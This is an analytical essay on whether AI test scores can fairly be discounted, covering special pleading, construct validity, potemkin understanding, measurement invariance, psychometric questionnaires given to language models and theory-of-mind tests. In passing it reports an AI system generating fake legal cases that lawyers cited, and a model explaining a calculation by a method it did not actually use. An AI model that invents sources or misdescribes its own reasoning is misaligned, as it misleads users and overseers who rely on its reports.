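# Discounting a passed test: the charge of special pleading in debates about AI capability

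## What the dispute is about

Researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks began as tests for people, such as IQ tests, university entrance exams and medical licensing exams. When a person does well on such a test, we usually conclude something about the person, for instance that she can reason or that she knows medicine. When an AI system gets the same score, critics often say that it lacks the ability, so it must have reached the score in some other way. Defenders of the system call this special pleading, which means exempting one case from a standard applied to others without a relevant difference to justify it. The critics reply that there is a relevant difference, because a test can measure an ability in people without measuring it in machines.

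Which side is right varies from case to case, and it depends mostly on one step in the critics' argument.

### The argument and its two readings

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The system passed test T.
2. People who pass T get credit for capacity C, the general ability that T is supposed to detect.
3. The system gets no such credit, because it lacks C.

The trouble is in the words "because it lacks C". A critic may have found this out independently of the score. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a system answers every addition problem on a test. If it looks up memorised sums in a giant table, it cannot add, because it has no way to answer a sum outside the table. If it has learned a general procedure, it can add, even if people use a different one. A critic who saw the system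 fail on new sums would have a reason, separate from the score, to say that it lacks the capacity. Step 3 would then be a conclusion from evidence, and there would be nothing wrong with the argument's form.

On the other reading, the critic has no separate finding. He assumes that the system lacks C and uses that assumption to explain the score away. This is circular, because the test was supposed to help settle whether the system has C, and he would give the same reply to a higher score. Millière and Rathkopf show how a definition can introduce this circularity. If the definition of a competence includes facts about its physical implementation in people, then a system that runs on silicon is excluded by logic rather than by evidence. A critic who defines understanding as something that only brains do therefore rules it out without having discovered anything about the system.

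Some arguments are hard to classify as special pleading or not. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, a self-described critic grants that computers keep performing feats that seem to show thinking, but still denies that they think. He bases this on the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. He argues that the feats demonstrate our progress in finding algorithms, while the computer does nothing more than it ever did. This gives a reason for his conclusion rather than restating it. But the reason applies to every computer whatever its score, so no further feat could count against it. If the premise is right, there was never any point in testing, and the critic has to defend the premise without using the scores.

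A critic can also cheat in step 2 by using a different standard for C than in step 3. In step 2, C might mean the ordinary, patchy reasoning of people who pass T, while in step 3 it means reasoning without error, which those people also lack. The philosopher Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that critics examine the performance of artificial systems closely but give very little of that scrutiny to the human performance they compare it with. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence.

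### When an exemption is justified

A driver is engaging in special pleading if he thinks everyone who runs a red light should pay a fine but exempts himself because he was late, when plenty of the others were late too. An ambulance crew also runs red lights without a fine, and hardly anyone objects, because the crew can name a difference that bears on the reason for the rule: a patient may die on the way. Unequal treatment is a fault only when there is no relevant difference between the cases, and whoever wants the exemption has to identify one.

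In testing, a difference between test-takers is relevant if it makes the score poor evidence of the capacity being tested. An optician takes reading the bottom row of a letter chart as evidence of sharp sight, but not if the patient has memorized the chart. Testing him with a second chart would reveal this. His red hair would be irrelevant, even if it distinguished him from the other patients. A critic who points out that an AI system is made of silicon, or that it learned from text, has identified a difference but still has to explain why it makes the system's score poor evidence of the capacity.

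The case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, has the same structure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. Hans could answer without his trainer present, and in 1904 a German commission concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans was reading small changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer.

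Pfungst showed that Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, which a child who can add does not. After that, nobody could fairly call it special pleading to deny Hans the credit a child would get for the same answers. A sceptic who had said in 1904 that Hans was not doing arithmetic, simply because horses cannot, would have been right about Hans but would have had no argument for it.

### Performance and capacity

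The dispute assumes that what a test-taker does on a given occasion can differ from what it is able to do. Cognitive scientists call the first performance and the second competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrates it with examples from language. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the relevant knowledge.

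Performance can overstate or understate knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats and passes an exam without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Because talk of "knowledge" may seem to prejudge the case of machines, they also define performance and competence in neutral terms. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions let us ask whether a machine has competence in this sense without first deciding whether machines have minds.

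The example of the cheating student also helps distinguish the two readings of step 3. Suppose a teacher gets a perfect algebra paper from a pupil she considers hopeless at algebra, and concludes that he copied. If she found his neighbour's answers in his pocket, she has evidence. If she points to two years of failed homework, she has weaker evidence, because he may have caught up. If her only argument is that he cannot do algebra and so must have copied, then no paper he handed in could have changed her mind.

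Psychologists can test whether a failure reflects a missing capacity or some other limitation, even in subjects who cannot explain themselves, and they have found cases of both. Firestone describes how babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain that failure, it became safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

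Millière and Rathkopf find that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes. Psychologists who study people also use it to discount failures. The two philosophers suspect a respectable motive, the wish to restrain those who see human abilities in software too readily. Unless the asymmetry can be justified, though, they take it as a sign of bias. Suspecting bias is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether any particular score should be discounted, since a researcher who applies the distinction unevenly can still be right that a given system passed by a trick.

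### Moving the goalposts and the AI effect

Special pleading is easily confused with moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after someone has met the agreed standard. Moving the goalposts can involve a single test-taker, while special pleading involves treating two test-takers differently under the same standard. A critic who agreed beforehand that T would settle the question, but asks for a harder test once the system has passed T, has moved the goalposts even if she would ask the same of people. A critic who never accepted T as a test of the system has not moved the goalposts, though she may still be guilty of special pleading if she accepts T for people.

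Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, gives an everyday version of the charge. A friend of the writer says that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence, perhaps superhuman, and that the goalposts shift each time AI improves. The article cites chess, which lost its importance in the discussion after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and the muted reaction when a model passed the Turing test (telling a machine from a person by text conversation) in 2025. But the imagined public of 1995 and the critics of 2025 are mostly different people. Unless a critic had accepted the old standard, the shift is a change in general opinion and doesn't make her inconsistent.

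That change in general opinion is called the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to reclassify the task. The paper adds that Alan Turing, who proposed the test, expected experts to explain away signs of intelligence in machines whose workings they understood. Pamela McCorduck gave the best-known description of the pattern in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. *The AI effect today* (2025) quotes the 2004 edition, in which she recalls that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a "chorus of critics" denied that it was thinking.

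The other standard formulation comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who is usually misquoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a page of his own website, Tesler writes that what he said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about the name of a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another word for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to do. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report by a Stanford study panel, uses "AI effect" in a milder sense, for the way people get used to a technology and stop calling it AI. People can stop thinking of a route planner as AI without changing their minds about what it can do.

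Tesler's version sounds like an accusation, but the pattern can be explained without bias. *AI Evaluation* (2014) starts from Marvin Minsky's definition of the field as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. It argues that machines have solved many such tasks without being intelligent, and that people then drop those tasks from the list. On this account, people have learned that the tasks can be done without intelligence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) explains the pattern differently, using arithmetic as its example. After calculators made exact arithmetic available to everyone, people valued it less as a sign of intelligence, and it became less common in intelligence tests. The standard changed for humans too, so the machine was not singled out.

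However, the explanation from 2014 can become circular again. Someone has to show that the machine solved the task without intelligence, and the fact that a machine solved it does not show this.

### How a language model is trained and tested

Most of the current arguments concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. It takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the settings so that the tokens that came next get higher probabilities. They then train it further. According to Millière and Rathkopf, this later stage typically includes curated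 examples of step-by-step reasoning for "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Reinforcement learning follows, strengthening whatever led to correct answers on problems with checkable solutions.

This history matters for testing because the training text may contain questions from a later test, or very similar ones. Training a model to predict the next token can also affect its performance in other ways. Mitchell cites a study which found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, made more errors on a task when the correct output was unlikely text than on an equivalent task when the correct output was more likely.

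To test a model, an evaluator gives it a prompt, containing the question and any instructions, and scores the text it returns. The prompt may contain the question alone (a "zero-shot" test) or include a few solved examples. It may ask for the answer at once or for intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. These choices can decide whether the model passes. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that Transformers, the design most language models use, cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single pass, and that each token they write before answering extends what they can compute. Evaluators can also limit the number of "thinking" tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers, and the same model may fail a problem under a low limit and solve it under a higher one, so a score applies only to the model with that prompt and limit.

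### What a wrong verdict costs

If people accept a score too easily, they credit a system with abilities that fail in use. Mitchell holds that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. She quotes a group of AI scholars who warn against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from correct answers to Olympiad problems, since such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. The scholars say such inferences are driving misguided policy and investment decisions. A hospital that chose a diagnostic system because of its licensing-exam score would be making the same kind of inference, and its patients would bear the risk.

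Dismissing a good score too easily hides what a system can do, and so does accepting a failure without question. An evaluator who allows only direct answers may report that a model lacks an ability that any user can bring out by asking it to work step by step. If that ability is dangerous, the people in charge of precautions will then prepare for a weaker system than the one they have.

Money can also depend on whether an AI system is judged to have reached general intelligence. Scientific American reports that under the partnership Microsoft and OpenAI revised on 28 October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines this as systems that operate largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work. The revised agreement requires an independent panel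 of experts to verify any such declaration. The panel would have to decide which test results to count and which objections to them rest on evidence.

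## How a test can be valid for people and not for machines

Critics who discount a machine's score often say that the test only works on people. This can be true even when people and machines get the same questions and the same marking, because a test's validity depends on more than its questions.

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets her drive for decades on roads he has never seen her use. He can do this because he knows that people who can merge into traffic and park on a hill will generally also brake for a child, even if no child appeared during the test. A self-driving car might merge and park perfectly and still fail to recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, so passing the same test gives the examiner much less reason to trust the car.

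### Validity and calibration

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the capacity it is meant to measure. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with tests made for people. They adopt a strict definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the score. A bathroom scale meets both conditions, because people have weight and a heavier person pushes the pointer further. A vocabulary test so easy that everyone gets full marks meets the first condition but fails the second, because differences in vocabulary don't affect the score.

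It can take a long time to show that a mental attribute exists. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that it differed from short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct.

Psychologists also have to calibrate a test on the people who will take it. To build a personality questionnaire, they start with a theory of which traits exist and write items that should reflect them. They give the items to a sample of the intended population, such as English-speaking adults, and use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to vary together. They rewrite or drop the items that don't fit and try again. This gives them a set of questions and evidence about how one population answers them. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to a language model with attaching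 a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

Psychologists apply the same standard to tests of people. They wouldn't use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess young children, because its makers designed it for older adolescents. They also check whether a translated questionnaire works the same way as the original before comparing scores. So a critic who asks for evidence that a human test works on a machine is not engaging in special pleading by asking.

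### Keystone questions

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a teacher can learn so much about a student from a short exam. There are endless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few of them. A student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can pick questions that catch all of them.

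The formal version starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations people can have, and Fₗ is the set language models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in Fₕ that agrees with f* on all of S equals f*. Any person who classifies every string in S correctly therefore understands the concept.

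Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think the long line comes first. The table shows how these two groups, and two machines that make mistakes no person makes, would answer "Is this a haiku?" for three poems.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 7-5-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | yes | no | no |
| Person: middle line has eight syllables | no | yes | no |
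| Person: long line comes first | no | no | yes |
| Machine A | yes | yes | no |
| Machine B | no | no | no |

The 5-7-5 poem is a keystone set by itself. Both kinds of mistaken person reject it, so a person who accepts it must have the correct interpretation. Machine A accepts it too, but it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, so it passes without understanding what a haiku is. An examiner could instead have used the other two poems, which together are also a keystone set because each human mistake leads a person to accept one of them. Machine A would fail that exam, and machine B, which rejects everything, would pass it. The two exams work equally well for people, but each machine passes one and fails the other.

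Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for language models if Fₗ = Fₕ, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. When a model answers the keystones correctly but misinterprets the concept, they call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages. The condition is sufficient, but stricter than an examiner needs. Her exam is valid as long as no model that misunderstands the concept can answer all her questions correctly. So showing that models make some mistakes people don't isn't enough to show that a given exam fails. A critic must also show that a model making such a mistake could pass it.

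A model's exam score is still useful without this condition. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, Mancoridis and colleagues expect it to get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But the examiner can't infer from the score how the model will do on other tasks that use the same concept, which are usually the ones people care about.

The framework treats every departure from f* as a misunderstanding, so it can't account for slips in real answers. Strictly applied, it implies that a poet who counts "fire" as two syllables on a bad day doesn't understand haiku. We set such errors aside in people as failures of performance, and anyone who applies the framework to machines has to allow them the same slips or explain why not.

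### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for potemkin understanding of 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used definitions as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers then asked the model to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance of the concept.

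The researchers report failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification to make 1 stand for guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples, and they got 40% wrong on each of the other two tasks. They made the fewest errors on classification, although it looks like their worst task in the paper's summary.

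Some of the errors are hard to explain if a model understands the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and seemed to recognise that they didn't. Other tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. In game theory, a task could require a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A student might know what Pareto optimal means and still fail that task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but there were at most nine of these per model. When the task was to write examples of psychological biases, no model failed more than 27% of the time.

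The classification questions about biases have a different problem, which is that their answers are matters of judgement. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer. A model's answer about whether a post shows "naive cynicism" can differ from that of two psychologists without showing that the model misunderstands the concept.

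The researchers did not give the same tasks to a comparison group of people, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and support this with selected examples. This is easy to believe for the rhyming poem but is a guess for the payoff tables. The argument depends on that guess, because if people who can define a concept also fail to use it 40% of the time, the definition is not a keystone for them either. Buckner's complaint about comparing machines with an idealised human applies here.

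Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether they had made the keystone too easy. They simulated a stricter one, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and found that it only modestly improved how well success predicted further answers. They also had models check their own work in two ways. In the first, a model wrote an example of a concept, and the researchers asked it in a separate query whether the example fit the concept. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded both those answers and deliberately spoiled versions of them. The reported failure rate on the second procedure was 0.62, again after doubling. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, undoes the doubling and gets 0.31.

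The two self-checks gave very different results for the same models. OpenAI's o3-mini was almost always consistent about its own examples, scoring 0.03 (lower is better on both checks), but it scored 0.66 on the grading procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on the first check, at 0.61, but had the lowest rate of any model on the second, at 0.36. If both procedures measured how well a model understands concepts, we would expect their results to agree more closely.

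All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Later work has found the same kind of gap elsewhere, though. *CORE* (2025) reports that models that failed a mathematics exercise could in most cases still recite the definition of the concept behind it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about a character's state of mind with applied questions about what the character will do and how to judge that behavior. On one benchmark, models scored between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. The researchers partly closed the gap by adding help to the prompt or training the models further, so at least some of the failures did not reflect a fixed limit.

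Asking a model to judge definitions may be a less reliable test of understanding than it seems. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models accepted definitions of software terms that the researchers had altered to make them false. One definition omitted the words "between the user and the system", so it also covered interactions between two systems. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model filled in what was missing without saying so. A helpful human reader might do that too, so accepting a false definition doesn't show that a model misunderstands the concept. But if a model also accepts false definitions, its acceptance of a correct one is poor evidence that it understands the concept.

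*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) accepts that models can explain things they can't do but disputes what follows from this. In people, the abilities to perform a task, explain it and spot errors in it tend to go together, so a good explanation is evidence that someone can do the task. In a language model, these abilities can be disconnected. Asked how it did a calculation, Claude described a sound method, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had used a different one. Its abilities to calculate and to explain were both real but weren't connected. On this view, when a model defines a concept and then misapplies it, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has no mechanism for applying the concept or has one that it failed to use, used wrongly, or overrode.

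The point about validity holds despite this objection. If a model's ability to explain a concept is only loosely connected to its ability to apply it, then a correct definition is weaker evidence that the model can apply the concept than it would be for a person. This is true whether we call the result an illusion of understanding or an uneven kind of understanding.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists had a name for this problem long before language models. A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the capacity in the same way in two groups of test-takers. Sühr and colleagues explain the idea with a simple model of how a person answers one item:

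Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item i, and ξ (xi) is the trait or capacity, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by one unit, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, such as a lapse of attention.

The standard definition, from Meredith, requires that F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every level y of the trait and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. Among people with the same level of the trait, knowing which group someone belongs to should not help us predict her score.

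A test can break this condition in more than one way. If a school sets an arithmetic problem as a long story in English, pupils who are new to English will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic. The intercept then differs between the groups, and a teacher could in principle correct for it by adding marks. If one class has calculators, nearly everyone in it gets the answer right, however good they are at arithmetic, so the loading is close to zero. No adjustment will fix this, because the score in that class hardly depends on the ability. Statisticians test for such differences by estimating the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and comparing them. A weaker property, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match.

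Machine A in the haiku example also violates Meredith's condition. Let ξ be 1 for a taker who understands haiku and 0 for one who doesn't, and let X be 1 for a correct answer about the 5-7-5 poem. Among people with ξ = 0, the probability that X = 1 is zero. Machine A also has ξ = 0, but it answers correctly every time. So the probability of a correct answer depends on whether the taker is a person or a machine, even when understanding is held fixed. The keystone account describes how a taker could pass without the capacity, and invariance adds something researchers can estimate from data.

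Sühr and colleagues try this with a personality questionnaire item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect only open-mindedness, one of the questionnaire's five traits. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. Squaring the loading gives the share of variation in the answers that the trait accounts for, in this case 36%. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the item had similar-sized loadings on two unrelated traits.

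The two numbers may not be comparable. The 470 people differed in personality, whereas the hundred runs of GPT-4 were all of the same model and varied because it picks words partly at random. If a model had a perfectly stable personality, its traits would not differ between runs, so differences in its answers could not reflect differences in those traits. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they list what to sample as an open problem. Treating each model as one individual would not easily solve the problem, because many of the thousands of public models are variants of a few originals.

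### Questionnaires given to models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated each model as an individual. They gave 56 models 29 personality and risk-taking instruments that large samples of people had already taken. The models included GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models, so the results are less dated than those for GPT-4.

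Their method relies on questionnaires that ask about a trait from both directions, as good ones do. To measure anxiety, a questionnaire might include a forward item, "I worry about things", and a reversed item, "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with both is probably inclined to agree with anything. On a scale from 1 to 5 with midpoint m = 3, let θ be a respondent's trait and b her bias toward high answers. Her average is θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reversed items. An anxious person with θ = 4 and no bias scores 4 and 2. A person of average anxiety, with θ = 3 and b = 1, scores 4 and 4.

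If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the forward items will score low on the reversed ones, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Among 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues found correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five personality traits. Among the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. If ρ is the correlation, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, or 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

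The models' scores clustered around the midpoint on every trait. This is evidence against one explanation for such a high share, that the models hardly differ in the trait because developers train them all to be similar polite assistants. That training should have pushed their scores toward the agreeable and calm ends of the scales. The biases also ran in both directions, with some models leaning toward high answers and others toward low ones. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

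The study also undermines a common defence of such questionnaires, that a model's answers are consistent with each other. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were consistent enough that a psychologist would normally take them as evidence of a trait, but this consistency disappeared when half the items were reversed. Across the 29 instruments, the higher the proportion of reversed items, the less consistent the answers were, with a correlation of −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The same happened on tasks where the model chose between lotteries instead of describing itself.

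A questionnaire can also pass some of the usual checks and still fail to predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores were related to each other as theory and human data suggest. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. The models then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to black and white house-hunters, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Their questionnaire scores correlated weakly or even negatively with what they did in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous", which can count against a candidate for a senior job.

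Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt questionnaire item such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one practical task for each questionnaire, and word counts are a rough measure of sexism in letters. Even so, someone who chose the model with the least sexist questionnaire score would have had no assurance that its letters would be less sexist.

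Other researchers report better results. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) finds support for most of its hypotheses about validity in GPT and LLaMA models, with stronger results for the more capable versions. *MindShift* (2025) calls the MMPI, a long-established clinical personality inventory, a valid tool for language models. When prompts told the larger models to lean toward a trait, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This shows that the inventory can detect a role a model has been told to play, which is a causal link of the kind Borsboom and colleagues require, but not that it detects anything about the model without an assigned role. *MindShift* also relies on the internal consistency of the answers, but Meyer and colleagues found that bias alone can produce this consistency.

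A more cautious approach is to test only whether a model's answers form a stable pattern, without assuming that they measure a human trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this with nine models and seven questionnaires, each given five times in Chinese and in English. A recurring pattern could help to tell models apart, even if nobody knows what trait it reflects.

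### From personality scales to ability tests

Most of the direct evidence that tests fail to transfer from people to machines comes from personality and attitude scales. It applies only partly to the exams and reasoning tests that most arguments about AI concern, because exam questions have right answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, draws a related distinction between items on which either choice is legitimate and items on which a choice can be wrong.

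A tendency to agree, or to pick the option marked B, can by itself produce a whole personality profile, but not a high exam score. A model that always picks B on a four-option exam with a balanced key gets 25%. Such biases do affect exams, and Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which one older model chose option A 34.6% of the time on a balanced set. They can raise or lower a score, but they don't explain how a model gets nine questions in ten right, and the finding of Meyer and colleagues gives no reason to think that bias produces those correct answers.

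Exam questions are also closer to what they test than questionnaire items are. Solving an equation is doing algebra, while ticking "agree" next to "I am inventive" isn't inventive. So when a model solves fifty equations it has never seen, the only doubt is how far its ability extends beyond them, and here the keystone problem applies in full. People who pass a law exam have usually learned a good deal that the exam doesn't test, such as the habit of not inventing precedents. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Language models had done well on the bar exam by then, but its makers had designed it for candidates who look cases up.

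Invariance can fail for ability tests even between two models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who trains a model further on legal text can raise its average score considerably, and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say this makes the model more intelligent in general. They also give little weight to a new "intelligence" benchmark's correlation with older ones. The correlation may only reflect how much computing power went into training each model, and if the older benchmarks didn't measure intelligence, correlating with them is no evidence that the new one does.

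The rankings of models seem to be more stable than their scores. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. Similarly, in Didenko and colleagues' tests of values, absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale between conditions, while the order of the models stayed largely the same. Sühr and colleagues accept ranking as a legitimate use of benchmarks, but they add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out placing a person in the same list.

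Doubts about language models' personality scores are well supported, while the doubt that an exam score means as much for a model as for a person is plausible but less tested. Sühr and colleagues' argument covers both kinds of test, but their worked example is about personality. A critic who wants to use this argument against a particular exam still has to show that the exam doesn't predict the same abilities in models as it does in people.

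### An uninterpreted score and a missing capacity

Suppose a nurse clips an oxygen sensor onto a patient's finger without noticing his dark nail polish, which can make the reading inaccurate. Once she notices, she stops trusting the number, but she doesn't conclude that his blood has no oxygen. She removes the polish or moves the sensor to an earlobe.

If a critic shows that a test doesn't transfer to machines, nobody yet knows what a system's score indicates about the capacity. The critic can then refuse the system the credit that a person would get for the same score, but can't conclude that the system lacks the capacity, because a system that has it could get that score too. Meyer and colleagues make this distinction when they conclude that the reported profiles are artifacts but warn against deciding too early that models have no dispositions at all.

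Mancoridis and colleagues have evidence for a somewhat stronger claim, because they also observed failures. A model that gets 40% of the editing tasks wrong is unreliable at those tasks, at least with those prompts, and that matters to users whatever the explanation. Concluding that the model has no grasp of the concept would also require ruling out that it has the ability and failed to use it.

If we can't interpret a good score, we normally can't interpret a bad one either. Someone who dismisses an IQ test when one model scores 130 can't cite the same test when another scores 80, unless she can show that the test errs in only one direction. The keystone account seems to show this only because it leaves out slips, so that a taker with the correct interpretation never gets a question wrong.

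## The dispute over theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. We use it when a friend beside a closed window says it's hot and we understand that she wants it open. Psychologists have long tested children for this ability with short stories, and in 2023 a language model correctly answered questions about some of these stories. The dispute that followed was over whether a test can be valid for children but not for machines. Researchers have since checked much of what each side claimed.

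### Stories about mistaken people

The standard tests use a character who is wrong about something, because a child could predict what a character with true beliefs will do from the facts alone. To predict what a mistaken character will do, the child has to distinguish what is true from what the character believes.

In the unexpected-contents task, an adult shows a child a crayon box that turns out to hold sweets, and asks what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. The right answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally hides a marble in a basket, and while she is out Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's situation says Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

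Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, turned both tasks into text for language models. He gave the models unfinished sentences about each story and recorded the probability of each completion. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports the results for GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's study. In one story, Sam finds a bag that she can't see into. It holds popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% when the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, and gave "chocolate" 99% when it was about what she believed. In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" 98% when the sentence was about where John thinks the cat is.

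Kosinski's preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), went through several versions, and summaries of it differ. Ullman, replying to an early version, says the best model performed like nine-year-old children. *Making sense of transformer success* describes results that already include GPT-4, in which GPT-4 performed like seven-year-olds and GPT-3.5 like three-year-olds.

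The 2024 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, has stricter controls. Kosinski matched each false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and added reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right, so a model that had merely learned to attribute false beliefs to characters would fail. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe this in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* as comparable to the performance of six-year-old children.

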